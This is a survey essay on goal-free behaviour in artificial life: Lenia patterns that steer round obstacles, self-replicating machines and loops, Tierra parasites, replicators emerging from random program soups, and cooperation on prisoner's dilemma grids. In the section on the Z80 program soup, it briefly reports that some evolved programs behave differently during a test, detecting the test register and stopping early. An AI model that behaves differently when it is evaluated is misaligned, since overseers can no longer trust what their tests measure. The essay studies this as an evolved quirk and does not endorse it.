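Moving patterns found by hand in Lenia often died when they hit something. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for rules that would produce sturdier patterns.

They gave the grid two layers, one for obstacles and one for the pattern. Any part of the pattern that touches an obstacle shrinks sharply. The pattern receives no other signal from the obstacle, so it can respond only to the change in its own shape, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch. The search had to find 132 numbers that set the rules for the pattern's layer, together with a starting patch of 40 by 40 cells. It worked like this:

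1. The program tries 40 random settings and records where the pattern ends up in each.
2. It picks a target position, usually a little beyond the positions reached so far.
3. It takes the stored setting that came closest to the target, often after changing it slightly at random, and simulates 50 steps with eight randomly placed obstacles.
4. It measures the difference between the final grid and a disc drawn at the target. It then works out how a small change in each number would affect that difference and adjusts them all to reduce it. This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it 15 or 125 times with new obstacles.
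5. It tests the new setting on 20 obstacle layouts, stores the result and returns to step 2. It does this 120 times.

The pattern starts in the left half of the grid, and all the obstacles are in the right half. It only has to hold together and move to reach the early targets, but it also has to get through obstacles to reach later ones. Machine learning researchers call such a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks a curriculum.

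Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 settings, and 486 of these gave stable moving patterns. Hamon and colleagues then ran each moving pattern 50 times for 2,000 steps among 24 obstacles, one of them placed directly in its path. A pattern's robustness is the share of these runs in which it was still a stable soliton at the end. Robustness was at least 0.95 for 261 patterns, so each of them survived at least 48 of the 50 runs.

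For comparison, Hamon and colleagues tried 117,000 random settings, which took about as many simulations as the ten runs of the search. Only 30 gave moving patterns, or one in 3,900, and 20 of those reached the same level of robustness. The search found about 16 times as many moving patterns. A larger share of the moving patterns were robust in the random group (67% against 54%), though 30 patterns are too few to support a firm conclusion. The patterns from the search were clearly better at moving quickly among obstacles. The robustness score doesn't measure this because it counts only survival, so a pattern that bumped into things and stayed where it was could still score well.

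The totals also make the search look more reliable than it was. In the preprint, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), two of the ten runs produced 183 of the 261 robust patterns, six produced between zero and six each, and the other two produced 26 and 38.

In the preprint, Hamon and colleagues also report tests with parts of the method removed. Patterns found without obstacles in the search moved faster in the open but were much less robust, especially to moving obstacles. The ability to withstand obstacles therefore came partly from meeting them during the search, much as natural selection adapts organisms to dangers their ancestors faced. When random mutation replaced gradient descent, most attempts ended with the pattern vanishing or spreading without limit. Drawing targets from the whole grid, without the curriculum, produced 110 moving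 patterns, still more than random settings did.

### Disturbances that the search did not include

Hamon and colleagues next tested the ten best patterns against nine kinds of disturbance that the search had not used, each at five strengths. The patterns almost always survived among up to 48 obstacles. They also survived when cells updated at random times instead of all together, although this made them move somewhat slower or faster. Most survived being rebuilt from far fewer cells, down to a limit. Fast-moving obstacles destroyed many of them, and enough random noise in the cells eventually made them disintegrate.

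In less formal tests, the patterns got past walls, corners and dead ends that the experimenters drew by hand. Several patterns on the same grid often stayed separate, even though they were made of identical cells, and some pairs moved along together. Occasionally a collision between two patterns produced a third. Hamon and colleagues also added a new kind of cell that attracted the patterns, so a person could lead one around by moving a disc of these cells. They found the rule for this attraction by trying random rules and judging the results by eye. The rule changed only how nearby cells affect one another, though the pattern's movement could naturally be described as wanting to reach the disc.

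In the most informative test, Hamon and colleagues erased part of a moving pattern with no obstacles present, and the pattern changed direction as it regrew its shape. This suggests that when an obstacle damages one side of a pattern, the local rules restore its shape and leave it facing a different way. If so, the pattern can steer without identifying the obstacle or choosing a route.

### Where the target was

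The search had explicit goals in the strict sense, because the program stored a target position and used it to determine what to change. Hamon and colleagues call the method an "intrinsically motivated goal exploration process", which researchers originally developed to model curiosity in children. But the program used the target only to calculate an error and never passed its coordinates to the cells. At the end, it kept a set of rules and a starting patch.

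The rules cannot contain a position on the grid, since every cell applies the same rules without reference to its location. These patterns also keep moving, although a starting patch could in principle encode a distance after which a pattern would stop. The obstacle test had no target and ran 40 times as long as the simulations in the search.

It is reasonable to say that the 261 patterns got their goals from the search, as Luck and d'Inverno's cup gets its goal from the person who uses it. But this can't explain the 20 robust patterns that came from random settings, because no target played any part in producing them. Hamon and colleagues did choose the general form of the rules, and their tests picked out the successes, but picking out a pattern that already survives obstacles does not give it a destination. The targets made such patterns much easier to find, but the patterns could exist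 without them.

In some other work on Lenia, a goal does explain a pattern's path. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained a separate learning agent, CARL, that sets itself varied goals and learns to reach them by making small local changes to the grid. CARL can steer an existing soliton in a chosen direction with few interventions. Someone who saw only the moving soliton might describe it in the same terms as one of Hamon's patterns, even though CARL's goal explains its path.

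Hamon and colleagues' wording shows how readily observers see an agent where there is none. In the preprint, they call all 486 moving patterns "agents". In the journal version, which reports the same patterns and numbers, they call them "moving stable solitons" and reserve "sensorimotor agents" for the 261 that passed the obstacle test.

### Turning away without training

Cool and colleagues studied four moving patterns from Chan's catalogue, which nobody had optimised to avoid anything. They made parts of the grid invisible, so that nearby cells' averages were calculated from the remaining cells. They started each pattern in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the invisible regions or travel along their edges. The fourth usually died on reaching them. Because each cell's neighbourhood extends some distance, a pattern could begin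 to turn before any of its cells were inside an invisible region.

To find out why, Cool and colleagues put a small invisible patch at each point of each pattern, one point at a time. The pattern generally turned away from the side the patch was on. Large turns occurred only when the pattern became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The points that caused them were next to points where a patch destroyed the pattern.

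Cool and colleagues argue that the rule restores a pattern's shape but not its heading. A pattern has the same shape whichever way it faces, so it can recover its shape after a disturbance and end up facing a new way. It could in principle turn towards the danger, and they say that the tendency to turn away is simply a property of each pattern. They call the behaviour "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but attribute it to the processes that maintain the pattern's shape, not to any representation of danger. The name describes how the behaviour looks and is not evidence of even functional affect.

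Cool and colleagues suggest that the Lenia patterns might have another kind of goal: to persist in the same form. They draw on the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who defines goal-directedness as returning to a stable state, called an attractor, after a disturbance. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom, but Heylighen excludes it by requiring that energy flow through the system. This requirement would also exclude Lenia, which has no energy. Cool and colleagues would prefer a scale that ranks the ball, the Lenia patterns and more complex systems.

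On such a scale the patterns have a goal, but not an explicit one. A defender of motivation could still argue that they have something close to a drive, because they keep their shape within bounds much as a rat does its blood glucose. Cool and colleagues measure how far a pattern is from its usual shape, but they calculate this distance from outside, and the cells do not use it. A thermostat, by contrast, contains a part that responds to the gap between the temperature and the setting. If returning to a stable state is enough for a drive, the ball in the bowl also has one.

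### What steering without a goal leaves open

A system can therefore steer past obstacles without an explicit goal, a central controller or purpose-built sensors, as Hamon's patterns do. They also seem to do this without motivation, unless one defines motivation so broadly that it includes any tendency to recover from a disturbance.

These Lenia patterns get past obstacles, but they have no destination. A dog going round a fence to reach a bowl of food will usually change its route if someone moves the bowl, but no location serves as a goal for a Lenia pattern in this way. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about planning, in which a system compares possible routes before taking one. Planning is possible in some cellular automata, however. People have built a programmable computer inside Life, so a large enough pattern could run a planning program and might well contain an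 explicit goal.

The experiments also do not test Simon's argument about competing needs. Hamon's patterns do not have to find food or store energy, so they never have to choose between feeding and avoiding a wall. Hamon and colleagues propose adding a need for food, conservation of matter, and situations that require memory to anticipate a disturbance. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) has already added conservation of matter to Lenia, and several kinds of pattern can share its grid and compete for that matter. A pattern that had to compete while running short of something it needed would be a much better test of whether an artificial system can do without a drive.

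## Patterns and programs that copy themselves without a goal

Hamon's Lenia patterns kept their shape among obstacles, but they rarely produced new patterns. A replicator is a pattern or program that causes further copies of itself to appear. It can fill all the available space, which can make it look as if it is trying to spread. Designers built the first artificial replicators to copy themselves, but in later experiments replicators formed out of random code without anyone giving them that task.

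### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. It seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use one description in two ways. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on the subject, sets out the scheme in symbols. A is a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, B is a copier that duplicates tapes, and C is a controller. If f(X) is the tape that describes a machine X, the whole replicator is

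(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

C first makes B copy the tape without interpreting it. C then makes A follow the tape as instructions to build another A + B + C, and attaches the new tape to the new machine. The tape only has to describe A + B + C, because B copies the tape.

Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine for a cellular automaton with 29 possible states per cell. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin's history of early self-reproducing machines, the machine and its tape would occupy about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. The first working version, which used a slightly extended rule, dates from 1994. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes how it scans its tape several times, to find where the copy should go, to measure the tape, to copy it, and to build and start the new machine.

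The tape is close to an explicit goal because it represents, inside the machine, what the machine will produce. But the machine only carries out the tape's instructions and doesn't compare the half-built copy with the description. It resembles a player piano, which holds a record of the whole tune and plays on if a string breaks. Pesavento says that the machine's rigid determinism and lack of fault tolerance make it a poor model of living things. These traits also make it a poor example of pursuing a goal in Okasha's sense, which requires a system to act on the difference between the goal and the current state.

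### Langton's loops

Von Neumann's machine can build anything that a tape describes. Langton showed in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1984) that a replicator doesn't need this ability. His replicator is a square loop that fits in an area of 10 by 15 cells, in an automaton with eight states per cell. Signals circulate inside the loop. Six of them each mean "extend by one cell", and two more together mean "turn left".

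An arm leaves the loop at one corner. Each signal that reaches this junction splits into two copies. One continues round the loop, and the other travels down the arm and takes effect at the tip. Each full circuit of the signals builds one side and one corner of a new square, so four circuits close it. When the tip runs into the arm, the colliding signals cut the connection between the two loops and start a new arm on each. After 151 steps there are two identical loops. Like von Neumann's tape, the signals serve both as instructions (at the tip) and as data to copy (at the junction). But the loop stores only "six forward, turn left" and has no description of a finished loop.

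If another loop already occupies the site, the builder pulls its arm back and blocks its own channel, which erases its signals one by one. The colony grows like a coral reef, with active loops at the edge and empty ones in the middle. The first loop reproduces four times, but its immediate offspring, though identical to it, reproduce only twice each because they have less free space around them.

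Langton excluded trivial copying by requiring that the pattern itself direct the making of the copy. Under one simple rule, for example, a single live cell soon becomes five, but the copying is due entirely to the rule. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, make the same distinction with a drop of red dye, which spreads through water without replicating. They propose as a minimum condition that a pattern change over at least two steps and produce any number of copies that go through the same changes. Both tests concern what causes the copies, so a loop passes them without having a goal.

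### Barricelli's numbers

Langton designed his loops by hand. Thirty years earlier, in experiments that began in 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli saw groups of numbers that nobody had designed begin to reproduce. He used the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) repeats these experiments.

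Barricelli's world was a strip of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In his first version, a number n copied itself n cells to the right, or to the left if it was negative, and when two numbers landed on the same cell, a different number appeared there. The numbers could therefore reproduce and mutate, but they never formed anything more complex than single numbers.

He then made reproduction depend on other numbers. A number n now moved n cells, and it made a second copy only if the cell it landed in had held another number, m, in the previous step. The second copy went m cells from where n had started. For example, a 3 in cell 10 moves to cell 13. If cell 13 held a 1 in the previous step, a second 3 appears in cell 11. On its own, a 3 travels along the strip and never multiplies.

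Under this rule, numbers formed groups that reproduced together. Some groups repaired themselves after damage, and some were parasites that could multiply only beside a host. Because a number suffers no disadvantage under the rule when it helps others, any cooperation within a group differs from the kind the prisoner's dilemma models, in which a player who cooperates gives up a higher payoff.

In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli added a board game called Tac Tix. When two groups tried to copy into the same place, the computer read part of each as a strategy for the game, and the winner got the place. *From Idea to Reality* reports that play improved in several runs, but a parasite disrupted further progress in at least one of them. Barricelli created the pressure to play well by making winning a condition of reproducing.

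### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray started with a working replicator and let it evolve. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which could only copy itself. It finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, obtains a free block of memory of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Each new program gets its own turns on the processor.

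When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but programs that make many errors are removed sooner. Random changes alter about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and other random changes occur at a lower background rate. A single ancestor fills the memory with about 375 copies in roughly 400,000 executed instructions. After that, a new program can only take space freed by removing an old one.

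Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case that Ray traces, a single bit changed in instruction 42, which turned the marker for the start of the copying routine, 1100, into the marker for the end of the program, 1110. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 and passed on only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copying routine, so its offspring could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra can run one another's code, though they can't overwrite it, so when the offspring searches for the marker 1100, it may find and use a neighbour's copying routine.

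Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to this parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could exploit them. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the address and length in the parasite's registers with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite uses its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite.

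The changed marker fully explains how the first parasite behaves, though it would be natural to call this theft and revenge. The nearest thing to a goal in the ancestor is a counter that starts at the program's length and drops by one with each instruction copied. Copying stops when it reaches zero. Its value determines what the program does next, but it records only how many instructions remain, so a program whose copy is full of errors stops at the same point.

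Ray's settings also determined which programs did well. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. In a later paper, Ray reports that evolution made the programs' algorithms 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. Some programs became more efficient by "unrolling the loop", a trick human programmers also use, in which each pass does the work of several.

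### Replicators from random programs

Since Ray wrote the ancestor, one could still say that Tierra's programs inherited his aim. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without an ancestor. Their main experiment works like this:

1. The computer fills a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing when the computer reaches them.
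2. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into a strip of 128 bytes.
3. It runs each strip from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps. The instructions can change any byte in the strip, including the program's own.
4. It cuts the strips in half and returns the halves to the soup.
5. It changes a few bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%, and goes back to step 2. Each such round is an epoch.

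The computer never scores a program, and it never adds or removes one. A program disappears only when its bytes change. The language has a read head and a write head, which both start at the first byte, and five instructions are enough for a copying loop:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `[` | Begin the loop |
| `{` | Move the write head one byte to the left |
| `.` | Copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
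| `>` | Move the read head one byte to the right |
| `]` | Go back and repeat, unless the byte at the read head is zero |

If we number the bytes from 0 to 127, the write head first moves left from byte 0 and wraps round to byte 127. The loop then copies byte 0 to byte 127, byte 1 to byte 126, and so on. After 64 rounds it has written the first program backwards over the second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' example replicator reads the same in both directions, so the reversed copy is exact. The second program's contents make no difference, because the loop overwrites each byte before the read head reaches it.

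The experimenters detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, and about as often without random mutation. In runs of only 128 epochs, they took over in 3 of 1,000, so the starting soup rarely contained a successful replicator. Even when the experimenters added a working replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. A lone replicator is second in its pair half the time, and the first program may then destroy it.

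Whether replicators appear depends strongly on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. Replicators can exist in SUBLEQ, and ones the researchers wrote by hand often took over the soup. But the shortest they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Many other sequences might also work, but a run of 16,000 epochs with 131,072 programs gives only about two billion chances.

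Cotler and colleagues prove a stronger result for cellular automata by constructing one that can carry out any computation but cannot support replication, even in their minimal sense. Its moving parts halt as soon as they meet or enter one another's territory, so none can pass on the information a copy would need. Computing power alone therefore does not guarantee replication, which depends on particular features of the system.

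### The 2026 re-examination

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded in 2024 that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. In July 2026 a partly overlapping team revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way to recognise a single replicator before it spread. Their detector runs a program next to random bytes, takes the result in the second half, runs that next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. It does this nine times and checks how many bytes consistently survive. They could then count how many programs each method had to produce, on average, before the first replicator:

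| How the programs arose | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction produced a replicator about six times faster than uniform random sampling, but the best random method was more than 50 times faster than interaction. The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program length apart.

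Sampling a whole new program changes 64 bytes at once, while an interaction changes only 1 or 2% of them until replicators begin to take over. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried random mutation at similar rates. When each byte had a 1% chance of changing, uniform mutation needed 440 million programs, far more than the soup. Mutation with the best mix of bytes needed only 990,000.

Interaction is thus a better search method than blind mutation, partly because it changes which bytes are common in the soup, but it isn't unusually good. The comparison with the best mix is uneven, because that mix depended on people who knew which bytes were instructions and how long the programs were. The random methods still found replicators without any program acting on another.

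Replicators need interaction between programs to spread, because one that arises by mutation in an isolated program has nothing to copy itself onto. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined copied pieces of code in too complex a way, replicators still appeared but did not take over. The soup doesn't need a goal of producing life, since the first replicator arises by chance and then takes over by copying itself.

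### Copying and solving problems

Also in July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added problems to a similar soup. Their programs were 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided 524,288 programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial, such as n² + n. Before a program could interact, the computer tested it on three values of n. A program that failed went on to interact with probability 0.3. One that passed did so with probability

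p = 1 − 0.3k/512,

where k is the average number of steps it used, up to 512. A program that passed in 256 steps therefore had a probability of 0.85.

The experimenters chose the polynomials, the test and the probabilities, so the pressure to solve problems came from them, as it had from Barricelli in the Tac Tix experiments. But the system never copied a program. Passing the test only gave a program more chances to interact, which helped its lineage only if its own code did the copying.

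Programs that could both copy themselves and solve problems evolved from random bytes. The first replicators to spread consisted of two instructions repeated 16 times, which filled all 32 bytes and left no room for anything else. The number of solved problems fell as they took over. Later replicators used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only four bytes to copy themselves, which left 28 for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems rose.

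This change also happened without the tests, because the compact replicators survived mutation better, but it took longer. The comparison is imperfect because removing the tests also let every program that came up for interaction go ahead. That should have sped up copying, so it can't explain why the change was slower.

In a minority of runs, programs behaved differently during the test. The computer put the value of n in a particular register for the test and set that register to zero for interactions. Some programs stopped early when the register was not zero, which saved steps and raised their chance of interacting. These programs branched on the value of one byte and contained no record of the advantage this brought, although an observer might say that they had learned to recognise a test and save their energy.

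Evolving their own copying mechanism did not make the programs better at mathematics, and the populations solved more of the harder problems when the experimenters had the system copy the programs instead.

### Copying and scarcity

Von Neumann remarked in 1949 that living things are so complicated that their existence seems a miracle. But if one ever arose by accident, he said, "from there on the rules of probability do not apply", because it would make many more. A replicator could spread quickly through the soup of 131,072 programs. Suppose it copies itself whenever it comes first in a pair and survives whenever it comes second. While replicators are rare, their number grows by half each epoch on average, and the descendants of a single one make up half the soup after about 30 epochs.

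Copying adds replicators, but they displace other programs only because space is limited. In Tierra the reaper removes old programs, and in the soup each copy overwrites another program. Together, copying and limited space explain why replicators persist and spread, and why those that copy more reliably replace the others. This is selection, and it works the same whether or not the replicators have goals.

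The five-instruction loop has no motivation in the sense that distinguishes a hungry rat from a full one, although a defender of motivation could say that the urge to copy is its motivation. A rat that has eaten enough stops eating, but the loop has no state that changes as its copies become more common. In a soup already full of its copies, it still writes its 64 bytes over an identical neighbour, which leaves the soup unchanged.

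## Cooperation on a grid of players that only imitate

Barricelli's numbers lost nothing by helping one another, so his experiments could not show whether cooperation can last without motives when the helper loses by it. A model that the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992 is a better test. Its players face a prisoner's dilemma, but they have no memory, do not recognise one another and do not look ahead. Earlier work had relied on memory. Alonso, Fernández and Fort recount in *Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata revisited* that the winner of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments was tit for tat, a program that cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move, which it has to remember.

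### Copying the best scorer nearby

Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, restate the rules. Each cell of a square grid holds one player, which is either a cooperator or a defector. A round works like this:

1. Every player plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself, and adds up the nine payoffs.
2. Every player looks at its own score and its neighbours' scores, and takes on the behaviour of whoever scored highest.
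3. All players change at the same moment, and the scores go back to zero.

Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player also plays against itself, which is odd, but Kolotev and colleagues suggest that a player could stand for a group whose members also interact with one another.

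The model is a complicated cellular automaton. A cell's next state depends on the 25 cells in the 5×5 square centred on it, so a full table of the rule would have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) entries, compared with 512 for the Game of Life. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, describes a pattern similar to a glider in the Game of Life, a "walker" of ten cooperators that travels through a region of defectors.

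Suppose b is 1.9. These are the scores in and around a 3-by-3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors (left), and a 3-by-3 block of defectors surrounded by cooperators (right):

```
cooperators in the middle      defectors in the middle

1.9  3.8  5.7  3.8  1.9        8    7    6    7    8
3.8  4    6    4    3.8        7    9.5  5.7  9.5  7
5.7  6    9    6    5.7        6    5.7  0    5.7  6
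3.8  4    6    4    3.8        7    9.5  5.7  9.5  7
1.9  3.8  5.7  3.8  1.9        8    7    6    7    8
```

On the left, a cooperator in the middle of an edge scores 6, because it plays with five other cooperators and itself. The best-placed defector touches three cooperators and scores 3 × 1.9 = 5.7, so it copies the cooperator. The defector diagonally outside a corner is next to a cooperator that scores 4 and two defectors that score 3.8, so it also becomes a cooperator. The block grows to 5 by 5, then 7 by 7, and keeps growing until it meets something other than defectors.

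On the right, each corner defector touches five cooperators and scores 9.5. A cooperator far from any defector scores 9, the most a cooperator can get. Every cell around the block has one of those corners as a neighbour, so the block also grows to 5 by 5.

In the next step, the middle of each side is now too far from the corners to copy them. The best defector there scores 5.7 and the cooperators facing it score 6, so the cooperators advance. This leaves a 7-by-7 square of defectors with a notch two cells deep in each side. Cooperators win along straight borders when 3b < 6, and defectors win at corners when 5b > 9. Both conditions hold when b is between 1.8 and 2, so neither strategy can eliminate the other.

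Kolotev and colleagues simulated the game from random starting grids. On average, about 70% to 90% of players cooperated when b was just below 1.8, and about 30% did when b was above 1.8. Above 1.8, the clusters keep moving, growing and colliding, and the pattern changes within a few rounds, but the share of cooperators stays close to 32%.

### Without a grid, defection wins

In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the cooperators disappear. If a fraction ρ of the players cooperate, a cooperator earns ρ per game on average and a defector earns 1.9ρ. When half of them cooperate, that is 0.5 against 0.95. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, write the change over time as

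dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)(U_C − U_D),

where U_C and U_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Since U_D is always larger in a prisoner's dilemma, ρ falls towards zero. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that a single defector is enough to take over such a population.

The grid leaves the payoffs the same but changes whom each player meets. A cooperator inside a block plays only with cooperators, while a defector whose strategy spreads is soon surrounded by other defectors and has nobody to exploit. Cooperators end up together because players copy their neighbours, not because cooperators seek each other out.

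### How easily the cooperation ends

The worked example depends on each cell also playing against itself, which gives a cooperator 1 and a defector 0. *The geometrical pattern of the evolution of cooperation* points out that this self-play is hard to justify if each cell stands for an individual. Without it, the cooperator in the middle of an edge scores 5, less than the defector's 5.7, so the block of nine survives at b = 1.9 but cannot grow. Nowak finds the same shifting balance between cooperators and defectors without self-play, with about 30% cooperators, but only when b is between 1.6 and 1.67.

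The payoff for mutual defection matters more. When it is 0, a player facing a defector gets nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so the game is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) notes that a tiny positive payoff leads to the same conclusions. With a large payoff, such as 0.5 for each defector, the defector that scored 5.7 in the example scores 8.7, and the cooperators stop advancing. When Alonso and colleagues simulated a version without self-play at this payoff, cooperation disappeared completely, with either four or eight neighbours.

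Cooperation can survive when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is only slightly higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Schweitzer and colleagues used payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 3.5 for exploiting, 0.5 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, which make a true prisoner's dilemma. They started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors on a grid where each player has four neighbours. The cooperators first shrank to a few small clusters, then spread until they were the majority.

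Cooperation also depends on whether the players all update at once. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance reran Nowak and May's model but let at most one player update at a time. They started with a single defector on a 99 by 99 grid. When all players update together, this start produces an elaborate symmetrical pattern in which cooperators and defectors both persist, but when they updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance argue that members of natural populations rarely all change at the same moment, so the original result may have little bearing on them.

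That criticism is fair for the original setting, but it does not hold for every value of b. Nowak shows a block of nine cooperators spreading through defectors at b = 1.59, with one-at-a-time updating and no self-play. He also explains that randomness generally hurts cooperators because they win along straight borders, which random updating makes irregular.

In another common rule, which Szabó and Fáth analyse, a random player compares its score U with the score V of one random neighbour and copies that neighbour with probability

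1 / (1 + e^((U − V)/K)).

K measures noise. When K is very small, a player nearly always copies a better scorer and never a worse one. When K is very large, it has an even chance of copying a neighbour, whatever their scores. With four neighbours and K = 0.4, cooperators survive only while b is below about 1.07. With four neighbours and K either close to zero or very large, they die out at any b above 1, so a moderate amount of noise helps them. With eight neighbours, cooperation can survive without noise.

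Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared imitating the best with the replicator rule, under which a player picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour scored higher, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. On a grid with four neighbours per player, cooperation lasted over a wide range of b when everyone imitated the best, but cooperators died out at every b when everyone used the replicator rule.

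Even the order of birth and death can decide the outcome. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) considers a simpler game in which a cooperator pays a cost to give each neighbour a benefit, and the game has only a small effect on reproduction. If a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, selection favours cooperators when the benefit is greater than the cost multiplied by the number of neighbours. If an individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, the grid gives cooperators no advantage over a well-mixed population.

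Placing players on a grid does not protect cooperation in general, but a single setting in which cooperation lasts is enough to counter the claim that it requires internal motivation. Motives also cannot explain why cooperation lasts under some rules and not others, because imitating the best, the replicator rule, and birth-death and death-birth updating are all equally mechanical.

### A minimum score for survival

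Alonso and colleagues restored cooperation at the payoff that had ended it. They added a minimum score, which represents food or other resources. A player still copies the best scorer nearby if that scorer reaches the minimum. If not, there is a 0.1 probability that the player does the opposite of what the best scorer did, and otherwise the player copies it.

With eight neighbours, a defector surrounded by defectors scores 8 × 0.5 = 4. Once the minimum is above 4, defectors in regions of pure defection fall short of it, and some cooperators survive at every b tested between 1 and 2. Cooperation is highest when b is close to 1 and the minimum is between 6 and 8, because a defector then needs at least four cooperating neighbours to reach the minimum. Above 8, even a cooperator surrounded by cooperators falls short, and the share of cooperators drops to about 10%. These cooperators remain because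 of the 0.1 in the rule. Nearly every best scorer is a defector, and one player in ten does the opposite of the best scorer.

Cooperation can recover without a drive, although the minimum score that Alonso and colleagues gave the players could be seen as one, similar to hunger. They also tried a version in which a player usually dies when the best score nearby is too low, leaving an empty cell that a neighbour's behaviour can later fill, and the results were very similar. A player that dies of a shortage has not responded to it, so a drive did not restore cooperation in that version. In both versions, defectors cannot prosper among defectors, and a few players switch to cooperation by chance.

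A third version comes closer to a drive. Each player also checks its own score, and tends to keep its behaviour if the score is high enough and to copy the best scorer if it is not. Cooperation rose over much of the range, but Alonso and colleagues also changed what happened when the best score nearby was too low. Players now did the opposite with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. This could account for the increase, so it may not show that responding to one's own needs helps.

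In *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, Fort and Viola removed copying. Their players get 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection, τ for exploiting and −τ for being exploited, with τ greater than 1. A player changes its behaviour if its total for the round is negative and keeps it if the total is positive. With eight neighbours, 56% of the players cooperated when τ was below 5/3, and this share fell in steps to 32% when τ was large. A calculation that ignores who is next to whom gives 46% and 33%, so most of this cooperation doesn't depend on clusters. It arises because a defector surrounded by defectors scores −8 and switches to cooperating.

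These players are about as hard to classify as the thermostat. Each player has a number that varies, and it changes its behaviour when that number is too low. But the number resets to zero every round, so a player that has done badly for ten rounds is in the same position as one that has done badly for one. Even if this counts as motivation, cooperation also occurs among Nowak and May's original players, which have no such threshold.

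### Whether copying the best scorer is a motive

The rule "copy the best scorer" does suggest a wish to succeed, as a defender of motivation could object, but it need not imply a motive because it also describes reproduction. In that reading, the score determines how well an individual reproduces, and the offspring of the most successful individual nearby takes over the cell. Huberman and Glance describe the update this way, with a player "replaced by the highest scoring player within its neighborhood". Nowak and colleagues also say that each step in their models can be read either as a death followed by a birth or as one individual learning from another.

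The same calculations describe people who copy successful neighbours and organisms that die and leave offspring. The people may well have motives for copying, but the organism that previously held a cell has not copied anyone or preferred a higher score. Cooperation lasts equally well in both cases, so it can't depend on the players wanting to succeed.

The modeller still chooses the rule. Moyano and Sánchez relaxed this a little by letting a player copy a neighbour's updating rule along with its behaviour, as offspring would. Some rules spread and others died out, but Moyano and Sánchez had supplied the list of rules. The modeller's purpose in choosing a rule does not give the players a motive, just as Hamon's search targets did not give the Lenia patterns a destination.

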